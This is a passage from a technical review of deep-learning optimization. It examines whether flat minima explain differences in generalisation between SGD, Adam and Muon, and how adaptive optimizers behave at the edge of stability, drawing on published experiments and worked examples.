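Other results suggest smaller differences. Im and colleagues found the same accuracy on new images for all five optimizers, and a low-loss path connected the AdamW and Muon models. Mao and colleagues' maps of predictions also showed little effect of the optimizer, except in convolutional networks. These findings are compatible with Pascanu and colleagues' position, because networks with similar accuracy on one test set can still differ in how much they forget or how well they survive pruning.

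Pascanu and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. The first is that rewriting the model might achieve anything an optimizer can, so researchers could fix one and vary only the other. They reply that some properties may be easier to obtain through the optimizer, especially when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is already fixed. The second is that learning from data may work better than building in preferences by hand. They reply that every optimizer already favours some solutions over others, and that researchers would do better to choose these preferences deliberately.

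## Do the plots explain differences in generalisation?

A popular account holds that SGD ends in flatter minima than Adam, and that flat minima generalise better to new data than sharp ones. The intuition is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and the same shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

One explanation is that SGD generalises better than adaptive methods because it finds flatter solutions. Plots can support this only if the performance gap is real, SGD's solutions are flatter by a measure that weight scale does not distort, and that flatness causes the better performance. The evidence on basin width is mixed, since Im and colleagues found wider basins for Adam than for SGD on two of their three networks.

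### The case against adaptive methods

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared SGD, with and without momentum, against AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam on four tasks. The clearest gap was on CIFAR-10, where a VGG network had a test error of 7.65% with SGD and 9.60% with RMSprop, the best of the adaptive methods.

The gaps were small on two of the three language tasks. RMSprop came close to SGD's test loss on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. On a sentence parser, the best scores on held-out data were 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam. On a second parser, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data.

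Wilson and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods generalise worse even when their training loss is equal or lower. The second parser's results support this, but the CIFAR-10 result is less clear because SGD was also ahead on the training images by the end of training. Some of the gap in test performance therefore comes from how well the optimizers fitted the training data.

They also constructed a problem in which adaptive methods fit the training data perfectly and fail on new data. A linear classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Feature 1 is the label itself, and features 2 and 3 always equal 1. Each example with label +1 also has one feature that no other example shares, and each example with label −1 has five. There are more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data exactly.

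Starting from zero, SGD only ever adds multiples of the training examples to the weights, which leads it to the shortest weight vector that fits. On this problem, the adaptive methods change all the weights that matter by the same amount at every step, so they reach a solution whose non-zero weights all have the same size. For a training set of two positive examples and one negative one, the solutions are:

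| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on features 2 and 3 | Size of other non-zero weights | Score of a new positive example | Score of a new negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.50 | 0.17 each | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Adaptive methods | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A new example's own features have zero weight, so only the first three features count. The adaptive solution labels every new example positive and is therefore wrong nearly half the time when just over half of all examples are positive, while SGD makes no mistakes. The proof leaves out Adam's ε and assumes that training starts from zero weights and uses the full dataset at each step.

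Flatness cannot explain this gap. The loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², where the rows of X are the examples and y holds the labels, so the Hessian is XᵀX everywhere. The two solutions therefore have the same sharpness and Hessian trace, and unnormalised slices through them along the same direction are identical. Filter normalisation would make the adaptive solution look 25% more curved, but only because its weight vector is 12% longer.

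### A theory of escape from sharp minima

*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2020) argues that minibatch noise makes SGD leave sharp minima sooner than Adam does, so SGD tends to finish in flatter ones.

Their model treats each optimizer as a continuous random process with heavy-tailed noise, in which very large jumps are much more common than under a bell curve. They found such noise when training AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One large jump can carry the weights out of a basin, so in this model the escape time depends mainly on the basin's width.

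They illustrated this with the function f(x) = min(x², a(x − 1)²), which has a basin at x = 1 that narrows as *a* grows. With *a* at 150, 500 and 100,000, the basin is about 0.16, 0.09 and 0.006 wide. The SGD process escaped from these basins in 10.1%, 65.6% and 100% of 1,000 runs, respectively, each 2,000 steps long.

Zhou and colleagues call a minimum flat if its basin is large, roughly by volume, regardless of curvature. An asymmetric valley, with some steep directions and some flat ones, can therefore count as flat. Neither the Hessian nor a slice close to the minimum measures this kind of flatness. Their test function cannot separate basin size from curvature, because its narrower basins are also more curved.

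They give three reasons why SGD should escape sooner. Adam averages its gradients, which smooths out large jumps, and it usually runs at a lower learning rate. It also divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which evens out the noise across weights, whereas SGD's noise is strong in a few directions and weak in the rest.

The derivation for the evened-out noise contains an error. It compares the optimizers by the volume of noise values that fail to push each one out of the basin. This volume shrinks as curvature and noise strength grow, but in the formula used it grows with them. In one dimension, with curvature λ, noise strength ζ and a constant h for the basin's height, a noise value y fails to escape if λζ²y² < h, or |y| < √(h/λ)/ζ. Cutting ζ from 1 to 0.1 makes that range ten times as wide. Under the paper's own approximations, the weak noise in most directions would therefore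 make SGD slower to escape than Adam.

The arguments from gradient averaging and learning rates hold despite this error. But SGD with momentum, the usual optimizer for image classifiers, averages its gradients just as Adam does, so the paper's argument for it depends on the faulty step.

The theory also assumes that the loss has positive curvature in every direction within the basin, although most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network are near zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis fails for extremely flat directions, but argue that solutions in basins with such directions often generalise well, so an optimizer does not need to leave them. They take the link between flatness and generalisation from earlier studies.

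Their experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where SGD had better test accuracy than Adam. Early in SGD's training, the noise became more heavy-tailed, and then accuracy rose quickly. They found a barrier on the line between checkpoints from before and after this change, and suggested that SGD had jumped from one basin to another. This is weak evidence, because a barrier on that line does not show that the optimizer crossed it.

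### Eight ResNets and their plots

Li and colleagues provide the comparison that comes closest to testing the account with plots. They trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with both optimizers, two batch sizes, and with or without weight decay. The table gives the test errors:

| Weight decay | SGD, batch 128 | Adam, batch 128 | SGD, batch 4,096 | Adam, batch 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.26% | 9.55% | 13.93% | 14.30% |
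| 0.0005 | 5.89% | 7.67% | 10.59% | 12.36% |

SGD had the lower error in all four pairs, by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points in three of them and by 0.4 points with the large batch and no weight decay. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 had a larger effect, adding 4.7 to 5.7 points to the error.

Li and colleagues drew filter-normalised curves and contour maps around all eight solutions. They claim that sharpness in such plots tracks test error even across training methods, but they do not discuss how SGD's ResNet-56 plots differ from Adam's. They also report no sharpness values for the eight networks, so readers have to judge the widths of the contours by eye.

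Even if sharpness matched error well across all eight networks, we would learn little about the optimizers, because every large-batch network has a higher error than every small-batch one. A measure that detected only batch size would put 16 of the 28 pairs in the right order without distinguishing Adam from SGD.

The training settings may also have favoured SGD. Li and colleagues ran Adam with its default β₁, β₂ and ε, and with the same learning-rate schedule as SGD. Weight decay lowered the small-batch error by 2.4 points for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. If they applied weight decay as an L2 penalty, Adam would have weakened its effect on weights with large gradients, which might explain some of that difference.

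### Tuning can remove the gap

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argue that a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD with momentum, because Adam can imitate it. Adam divides each step by √v̂ + ε. If ε is far larger than the gradients, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum with a rescaled learning rate. With ε = 100, for example, steady gradients of 1 and 0.001 give divisors of 101 and 100.001.

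Choi and colleagues used Wilson and colleagues' code to train VGG on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, RMSprop and Adam again had higher test errors than the non-adaptive methods. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In Choi and colleagues' own training setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to remove the gap.

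A very large ε switches off most of Adam's rescaling, so closing the gap that way is compatible with the view that rescaling hurts generalisation. Their best ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, used Nadam with ε = 9,475, which makes it almost non-adaptive. Closing the gap by tuning the schedule is stronger evidence against that view, because it did not depend on changing ε.

Choi and colleagues used tens to hundreds of trials per optimizer and did not vary the batch size, so their results may not apply to Li and colleagues' large-batch runs. Wilson and colleagues' finding still applies to anyone who tunes only the learning rate and its decay. But a gap that depends on tuning cannot be a fixed property of Adam. If flatness explains the gap, tuning that removes the gap should also remove the difference in flatness. Choi and colleagues did not test this, because they compared error and training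 speed, not curvature.

### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known attempt at a measure of flatness that weight scale does not distort. In one common version, it is the largest rise in loss that small relative changes to the weights can cause:

S(w) = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i

With ρ = 0.1, each weight can move by up to 10% of its own size. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² from the earlier section on weight scale, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions but very different raw sharpness. Their adaptive sharpness is the same, because the worst case at either point is to enlarge both weights by 10%, which raises w₁w₂ to 1.21 and the loss by 0.022.

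Another version averages over random changes instead of taking the worst one. For small ρ at a minimum, it is approximately

(ρ²/2) · Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

This is close to what a filter-normalised slice measures, except that it uses the square of each weight instead of the average over a filter. It can therefore handle the rescaling of a single neuron, which filter normalisation cannot.

Rescaling individual weights does not change adaptive sharpness if the network's function stays the same. The measure is not designed for symmetries that mix weights, such as those between queries and keys in an attention head. It also depends on the scale of the output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its scores lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any prediction, so researchers sometimes normalise the scores before measuring sharpness.

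### Does sharpness track test error?

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tests whether adaptive sharpness predicts performance in large sets of trained networks. It considers a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error correlate closely, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

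| Networks | Number | Relation between adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Close to zero or negative, although errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% |
| CLIP models, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Did not identify the best models; flatter ones did worse on altered or unusual images |
| BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | Correlation never above 0.04 |
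| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No strong positive correlation even within those groups, and −0.68 in one case |

A negative correlation means that sharper networks had lower error. Neither hypothesis held in any of the five sets. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used only runs with a training error of at most 1%, so measuring sharpness far from a minimum does not explain the failure there.

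Adaptive sharpness did track the learning rate. Networks trained with larger learning rates were flatter, especially within groups that shared the same augmentation. A larger rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, so flatness then appears to predict good performance. In fine-tuning, a large rate can erase useful features of the pretrained model, so the flatter networks do worse on unusual images. The sign of the correlation between flatness and performance therefore depends on whether a large learning rate helps.

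SGD and Adam run at different learning rates and take steps of different lengths, so a difference in flatness between them may partly reflect those differences. However, the CIFAR-10 networks all used SGD with momentum, some with SAM added, so these experiments test whether flat minima generalise better rather than whether SGD finds flatter minima than Adam does.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to solve, a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the size of the largest coefficient. A small sum suits data in which few features matter, while a small maximum suits data in which many features matter equally, so no single definition of sharpness can predict generalisation on all data.

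The same two quantities favour different solutions to Wilson and colleagues' problem. With three training examples, the sizes of the weights add up to 2.0 for SGD and 2.5 for the adaptive methods, which favours SGD. The largest weight is 0.50 for SGD and 0.25 for the adaptive methods, which favours the adaptive methods' solution, the one that labels everything positive.

### Measurements across optimizers

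Some direct comparisons support the popular account. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), SGD with momentum reached flatter minima than AdamW and had a smaller generalisation gap at every learning rate tested. AdamW's solutions were sharpest at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. Those rates are high for AdamW, so the results may reflect a poor choice of learning rate as much as a difference between the optimizers.

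The choice of flatness measure can also reverse the ranking of optimizers. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares small networks trained with Adam and SGD for 15 passes through CIFAR-10. The Adam network was sharper on an ordinary measure, scoring 1,157 against 781 for SGD. The SGD network was sharper when the measure was rescaled by the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the weights affect the predictions. It scored about 363,000 against about 235,000 for Adam. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 76.3% for Adam and 76.6% for SGD.

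In the paper's main comparison, Adam reached a flatter solution on the rescaled measure and was slightly less accurate. The paper cautions that neither result is directly comparable across optimizers, because Adam rescales its steps, which changes the geometry in which sharpness is measured.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, provide the most useful test because they tuned each optimizer separately and repeated each run many times. They trained a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon. One version rescales the weight matrices to a fixed size before each step, and the other uses decoupled weight decay. They ran a search of 128 to 512 trials per optimizer to find the settings with the best validation accuracy. They did this both for a fixed learning rate and for one that falls linearly during training, and then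 averaged 64 runs in each case. (A later section covers the same paper's stability experiment.)

| Learning rate | Optimizer | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Generalisation gap (points) | Raw sharpness | Adaptive sharpness (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon, normalised weights | 97% | 90% | 7 | 69 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | Muon, decoupled decay | 98% | 90% | 8 | 58 | 0.96 |
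| Fixed | SGD | 87% | 80% | 7 | 62 | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 91% | 87% | 4 | 134 | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon, normalised weights | 100% | 94% | 6 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Decaying | Muon, decoupled decay | 100% | 93% | 7 | 13 | 0.70 |
| Decaying | SGD | 98% | 92% | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 99% | 92% | 7 | 105 | 0.56 |

At the fixed learning rate, sharper runs of the same optimizer tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The correlation was 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness, depending on the optimizer, and 0.27 to 0.49 for raw sharpness. Čović and colleagues conclude that the link between flat minima and generalisation holds for Muon about as well as for Adam and SGD.

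The link between lower sharpness and a smaller generalisation gap did not hold across optimizers. At the fixed rate, Muon had less than half of Adam's adaptive sharpness but almost twice its generalisation gap. Across the four optimizers' averages, lower sharpness tended to go with a larger gap, although four points are too few to establish a trend.

With the decaying learning rate, Muon went from flattest to sharpest by adaptive sharpness, yet it still had the highest validation accuracy. SGD was the flattest by both raw and adaptive sharpness. Adam's raw sharpness was about 35 times SGD's, but the two reached the same validation accuracy with nearly equal generalisation gaps. In this benchmark, sharpness alone could not be used to tell which optimizer generalised best.

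The correlation within each optimizer also disappeared under the decaying rate. A possible reason is that at a fixed learning rate the weights are still fluctuating when training stops, so a run that stops at a bad moment could have both high sharpness and poor validation accuracy. This fits the variation in SGD's validation accuracy between runs, which was 5.7 points at the fixed rate and only 0.2 points under the decaying one. If this explanation is right, the correlation reflects unfinished training more than the properties of the minima.

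Because each optimizer's runs form a separate cluster, Čović and colleagues suggest that adaptive sharpness still depends partly on how the weights represent the network. This assumes that a perfect measure of flatness would predict the gap between optimizers, but the clusters are equally compatible with flatness not determining it. Other properties may matter more. For example, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* links Muon's advantage to wider margins between classes and more varied internal representations.

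### What would count as an explanation

To explain differences in generalisation, flatness would have to predict test error across optimizers. Researchers would need to choose a measure of flatness in advance, tune each optimizer separately, and check whether the flatter of two solutions from different optimizers has the lower test error. The measure should also predict cases like Choi and colleagues' experiments, where the difference in test error disappeared.

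Even if flatness predicted test error, that would not show that it causes the difference, because a learning rate can change each separately. Testing the cause requires changing flatness while holding everything else fixed. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling does this for raw sharpness and rules it out as the cause. Rescaling leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged, so testing that needs a different experiment.

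*Sharpness-Aware Muon* (Zhai, Yan and Zhang, 2026) combines Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), so that each update uses the gradient from a point slightly uphill. One version takes the uphill direction from a fresh gradient, which doubles the number of gradients computed per step, and another reuses Muon's momentum.

Both versions generally improved on plain Muon, with higher test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and lower validation loss for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The version that reuses momentum did best overall, so the gain does not depend on the extra gradient. But the uphill step changes every gradient during training, and so the whole path, which means the improvement could come from something other than flatness. For the language model, lower validation loss could also mean only that training made faster progress.

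A cleaner test would take a network trained with Adam and move its weights along a path that keeps the training loss constant while lowering the adaptive sharpness to the level of an SGD solution. If flatness explains the gap, the test error should fall towards SGD's, and sharpening the SGD network in the same way should raise its error towards Adam's. If the errors barely change, the difference in flatness is a side effect of the optimizer and does not explain why one network generalises better.

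## Can a fixed picture show what limits an adaptive optimizer's steps?

Sharpness limits how long an optimizer's steps can be, whether or not it is linked to generalisation. That limit depends on the learning rate and, for an adaptive method, on how the optimizer rescales each gradient, but a height map of the loss shows neither.

### Stability on a quadratic

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The valley from the first section has curvatures of 100 along x and 1 along y, so η has to stay below 0.02.

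Now suppose an adaptive method divides the slope in x by 10 and the slope in y by 1. The updates become

x ← x − η · 100x/10 = (1 − 10η)x

y ← (1 − η)y

The optimizer's effective curvatures are now 10 and 1, so it stays stable up to η = 0.2. At η = 0.19, each step brings x 10% closer to the valley floor, as gradient descent did at η = 0.019, but y halves in a little over 3 steps instead of 36.

In general, if D is the diagonal matrix of divisors, the 2/η rule applies to the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian D⁻¹H, which is H with each row divided by the corresponding weight's divisor. This eigenvalue is called the preconditioned sharpness.

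The divisors depend on recent gradients, so they change during training. A divisor of 10 for x corresponds to a typical slope of 10, which occurs when x is about 0.1 from the floor. If x settles to within 0.01 of the floor, its typical slope drops to 1, and so does the divisor. Dividing by 1 leaves the full curvature of 100, so the largest stable learning rate is 0.02 again, although the surface has not changed.

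RMSProp can end up in a steady oscillation on this valley. With η = 0.01, x jumps between 0.005 and −0.005, where its slope has size 0.5. RMSProp divides the gradient by this size, so the effective curvature along x is 100/0.5 = 200, which is exactly the stability limit, 2/η. The other variable jumps between the same two values with a slope of size 0.005, so its effective curvature is 1/0.005, also 200. Both directions are at the stability limit, although the map shows one as a hundred times more curved than the other.

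### Why training does not diverge

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but a network's curvature changes as the weights move. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 2/η = 200 by about step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth along the top eigenvector in growing swings, and the loss rose. On a quadratic, the weights would have diverged, but here the sharpness fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

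The explanation needs third derivatives of the loss. Take

L(x, y) = ½yx²

This valley has its floor at x = 0, and the curvature across it is y. The slope along y is ½x², which is positive on both walls, so an optimizer that oscillates between the walls drifts towards smaller y, where the valley is flatter.

Let the learning rate η be 0.5, so that the curvature limit is 4, and start at x = 0.5 and y = 4.2. Over three steps, x moves to −0.55, 0.59 and −0.61, while y falls to 4.14, 4.06 and 3.98. The curvature is now below the limit, and the swings in x start to shrink. A slice along the valley floor would be level, because the loss there is zero for every y. y falls because x swings across the valley, and the size of the swings depends on the learning rate.

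### Adam's limit of 38/η

Momentum raises the limit, because averaging cancels gradients that alternate in sign. At the boundary of stability, a weight on the loss ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere, jumps between x and −x, so its gradient alternates between Sx and −Sx. Adam's running average m alternates as well, with some size M. Each update of the average gives

M = −β₁M + (1 − β₁)Sx, so M = Sx · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

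At β₁ = 0.9 the average is only a nineteenth of the gradient. To carry the weight from x to −x, the step ηM has to equal 2x, which gives

S = 2(1 + β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η) = 38/η

When β₁ = 0, the formula reduces to 2/η. For Adam, S is the preconditioned sharpness, assuming the divisors change slowly enough to be treated as fixed.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. At every learning rate, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off close to 38/η. When they changed β₁, the plateau moved to the value given by the formula. The prediction held even with β₂ = 0.9, which lets the divisors change much faster than usual. They saw the same behaviour in a convolutional network and in Wide ResNets, and with eight other adaptive variants, including AdamW,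 RMSProp and Adagrad, each of which levelled off at its own limit. The one exception was at extremely small learning rates, where the plateau was sometimes lower.

They also ran a "frozen" Adam, with divisors copied from the middle of an earlier run and then held constant. Its preconditioned sharpness levelled off at 38/η too, and its raw sharpness mostly stopped rising, whereas with ordinary Adam the raw sharpness kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off.

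Over 200 steps examined closely, the weights start to swing and the gradients grow when the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit. The divisors grow with the gradients and bring the preconditioned sharpness back down, so training becomes stable again while the weights stay in the sharp region. Gradient descent behaves differently because it has no divisors to adjust and can recover only by moving somewhere flatter. At a larger learning rate, Adam also recovered by moving somewhere flatter.

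### What a comparison of final sharpness compares

The meaning of final sharpness therefore depends on the optimizer. Full-batch gradient descent that trains at the edge of stability finishes with sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles the final sharpness. A difference in final sharpness between two such runs mostly reflects their learning rates.

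Adam has no fixed limit on raw sharpness. At η = 0.001, its limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38,000. This corresponds to a raw sharpness of 38,000 if every weight has a typical gradient of 1, but only 38 if the typical gradients are 0.001.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with Adam until the training loss reached 0.1, and found sharper solutions at smaller learning rates and at smaller values of β₂. Networks trained with larger values of either setting also generalised better. Adam found a sharper solution than momentum gradient descent whenever the two took about the same number of steps. But momentum with a small learning rate found a sharper solution than Adam with a large one, so Cohen and colleagues do not claim that Adam finds sharper solutions in general.

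In the VGG-like comparison in the previous section, Adam's raw sharpness was far higher than SGD's, but their accuracy was the same. Part of the difference in sharpness may be because Adam can train stably in regions where SGD could not stay.

Preconditioned sharpness does not rank optimizers fairly either. At the edge of stability, each optimizer's preconditioned sharpness is close to its own limit, so dividing by that limit gives about 1 for all of them. This ratio measures how close training is to instability, not which solution is flatter.

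### Averaging out the oscillation

At the edge of stability, the optimizer's steps mostly swing it back and forth across the valley, which makes its path hard to analyse. Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead model the path's local average with a smooth curve, which they call a central flow.

Suppose the weights swing along one eigenvector u, so that w = w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the averaged position and x averages zero. Expanding the gradient around w̄ gives three terms:

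∇L(w) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The second term causes the swings and averages to zero. The third does not, because x² is never negative. On average, the weights therefore follow

dw̄/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². The swings act as a penalty on sharpness.

Only σ² is still unknown. Since the sharpness stays at about 2/η, σ² must be exactly large enough to stop it from rising:

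σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

For example, let the downhill direction −∇L be (3, 4) and let ∇S be (2, 0), so moving straight downhill would raise the sharpness. Then σ² = 2 · 6/4 = 3, the penalty contributes −(3, 0), and the average motion is (0, 4). The flow keeps the part of the downhill direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged, so it moves along the boundary of the stable region, the set of weights with sharpness of at most 2/η.

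When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it. On a range of small networks, the central flow stayed close to the real path of gradient descent, while the usual model without oscillations drifted away from it. The flow also predicted how much higher the training loss is on the valley walls than at the averaged position.

The boundary of the stable region depends on the learning rate, so it is not a feature of the loss surface. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the boundary from a sharpness of 200 to 100, which puts it in a different place on the same plot. Cohen, Damian and colleagues draw the stable region only in cartoons. They point out that even one unstable direction requires three variables: the swing along that direction, the sharpness and everything else. Their two-dimensional drawings leave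 out either the swings or the sharpness.

The analysis shows that once RMSProp has trained at the edge of stability for a while, its divisors usually approach the solution of an optimisation problem that involves the Hessian, even though RMSProp never computes the Hessian. When the learning rate is large, this solution makes the harmonic mean of the weights' step sizes as large as stability allows. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, it gives steps of 0.02 and 2 times the slope, the longest stable step in each direction. If the valley lies at 45 degrees to the axes, it gives 0.02 times the slope for both weights. Raising the learning rate further does not directly lengthen the steps, because the swings grow and the divisors grow in proportion. So even if a plot gave the learning rate, a reader could not tell from it how far RMSProp moves.

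The swings also affect the optimizer's path. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the sharpness penalty from the RMSProp flow, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

Their flows cover only full-batch training without momentum, and take too much computation for large networks. They are less accurate at large learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and with activations that have kinks, such as ReLU. Regis and Chewi (2026) have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. In a small network trained with AdamW, the flow's preconditioned sharpness settled at the correct value, and the flow tracked the weights better than a model that leaves out the oscillations.

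### Curvature along the step

Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found runs in which the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above its limit while training continued normally. They propose a different quantity, the active curvature, which is the curvature of the preconditioned Hessian along the preconditioned gradient. It is an average of all the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector.

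Suppose one direction has a preconditioned curvature of 4 and another has 1.9, on a scale where the limit is 2. If 5% of the squared gradient lies along the first direction and 95% along the second, the preconditioned sharpness is 4 but the active curvature is 2.0. In an extreme case, a weight sits at its minimum. It has no gradient, so its divisor shrinks towards zero and its preconditioned curvature becomes very large, but it cannot make training unstable because it never moves.

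Fong and Yang trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch Adam. These are medians over the second half of training, with the limit scaled to 2:

| β₁ | Learning rate | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.17 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
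| 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.07 | 1.97 |

The two measures agree at β₁ = 0.9 and moderate learning rates, the conditions Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues used in many of their runs. They differ when momentum is weak or the learning rate is high. Active curvature also stayed near 2 in most of the other networks that Fong and Yang tested, though its median was only 1.47 for an LSTM with β₁ = 0.9.

Without momentum, a step lowers the loss if the gain from going downhill exceeds the penalty for curvature along the step. The two are equal when the active curvature, averaged over the step, is 2, which is why the limit is 2. This is exact for any smooth loss. Fong and Yang also prove that, under certain conditions, Adam cannot stay far above or below the limit indefinitely. Their proofs with momentum cover only simple quadratics, and with β₁ = 0.9 they do not rule out runs that settle above the limit because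 the weights are converging.

The theory predicts that successive gradients point in nearly opposite directions at the edge, and the experiments show long stretches of these reversals while the loss keeps falling. In one run without momentum, the loss at the midpoint between consecutive positions was about half the loss at the positions. A path plot of every step would therefore mostly show the swings, while a plot of midpoints or running averages would show the slower movement that lowers the loss.

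### Muon above the limit

Čović and colleagues looked for the same plateau in Muon. Čović and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on part of a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, for 1,000 full-batch steps at each of two learning rates. To define a preconditioned Hessian, they wrote Muon's update as a matrix multiplied by the momentum M:

UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) · M

Muon adds gradients up where Adam averages them, so the limit on its preconditioned sharpness for a fixed preconditioner is 2(1 + μ)/η, or 3.8/η with μ = 0.9. Muon's preconditioned sharpness exceeded that limit without the loss diverging. Its raw sharpness rose until the network converged, then fell quickly, whereas raw sharpness levelled off with Adam and RMSProp.

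Čović and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian, so that matrix's largest eigenvalue overstates the risk of instability. They did not test this, but one could do so directly by measuring the curvature along Muon's steps, as Fong and Yang's active curvature suggests.

The limit may also not apply to Muon. It assumes a preconditioner that changes slowly, but Muon recomputes its own at every step from the current momentum, which at μ = 0.9 mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients. Adam's squared-gradient average at β₂ = 0.999 covers about a thousand. Muon's preconditioner is not unique either. Rescaling from the right, as M · (MᵀM)^(−1/2), gives the same UVᵀ as rescaling from the left, so every step would be the same, but the preconditioned sharpness could differ. Čović and colleagues leave Muon's exact stability limit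 as an open question.

### Minibatches and large models

Nearly all of these results come from full-batch training, but developers train large models on minibatches. Before the work on Adam, *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) studied SGD with momentum on image, translation and language models. Training succeeded only when the weights reached a region with a sharpness of about 2/η or less. One Wide ResNet without batch normalisation diverged within 3 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When the learning rate was raised gradually to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell as the rate increased, and training succeeded.

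Sharpness measured at the start of training did not always predict whether a network would diverge. Some transformers began below the limit but diverged because their sharpness rose quickly in the first steps. A slice drawn around the initial weights would have made these networks look safe.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found similar behaviour with minibatch Adam. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch limit of 38/η at the largest batch size and settled lower at smaller ones. One proposed reason for the lower values is that gradient noise makes training unstable at lower curvatures. In minibatch training, the full-batch limit is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a prediction.

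In minibatch training, the relevant curvature may be the curvature along the minibatch gradients. Fong and Yang cite Andreyev and Beneventano's earlier finding that SGD trains near a limit on this curvature. In Fong and Yang's own tests with Adam, the effect of batch size depended on β₁, and there is still no theory for Adam with noisy gradients.

Researchers can now track curvature in large models, though it takes a lot of compute. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the preconditioned sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the preconditioned Hessian, which gradually turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. Starting from the previous step's eigenvector instead of a random vector reduces the number of multiplications to about five. This works because the top eigenvector usually turns by less than 6 degrees per step, at least in a four-layer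 transformer small enough for an exact calculation. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as two backward passes, so measuring at every step would still take several times as much compute as the training itself.

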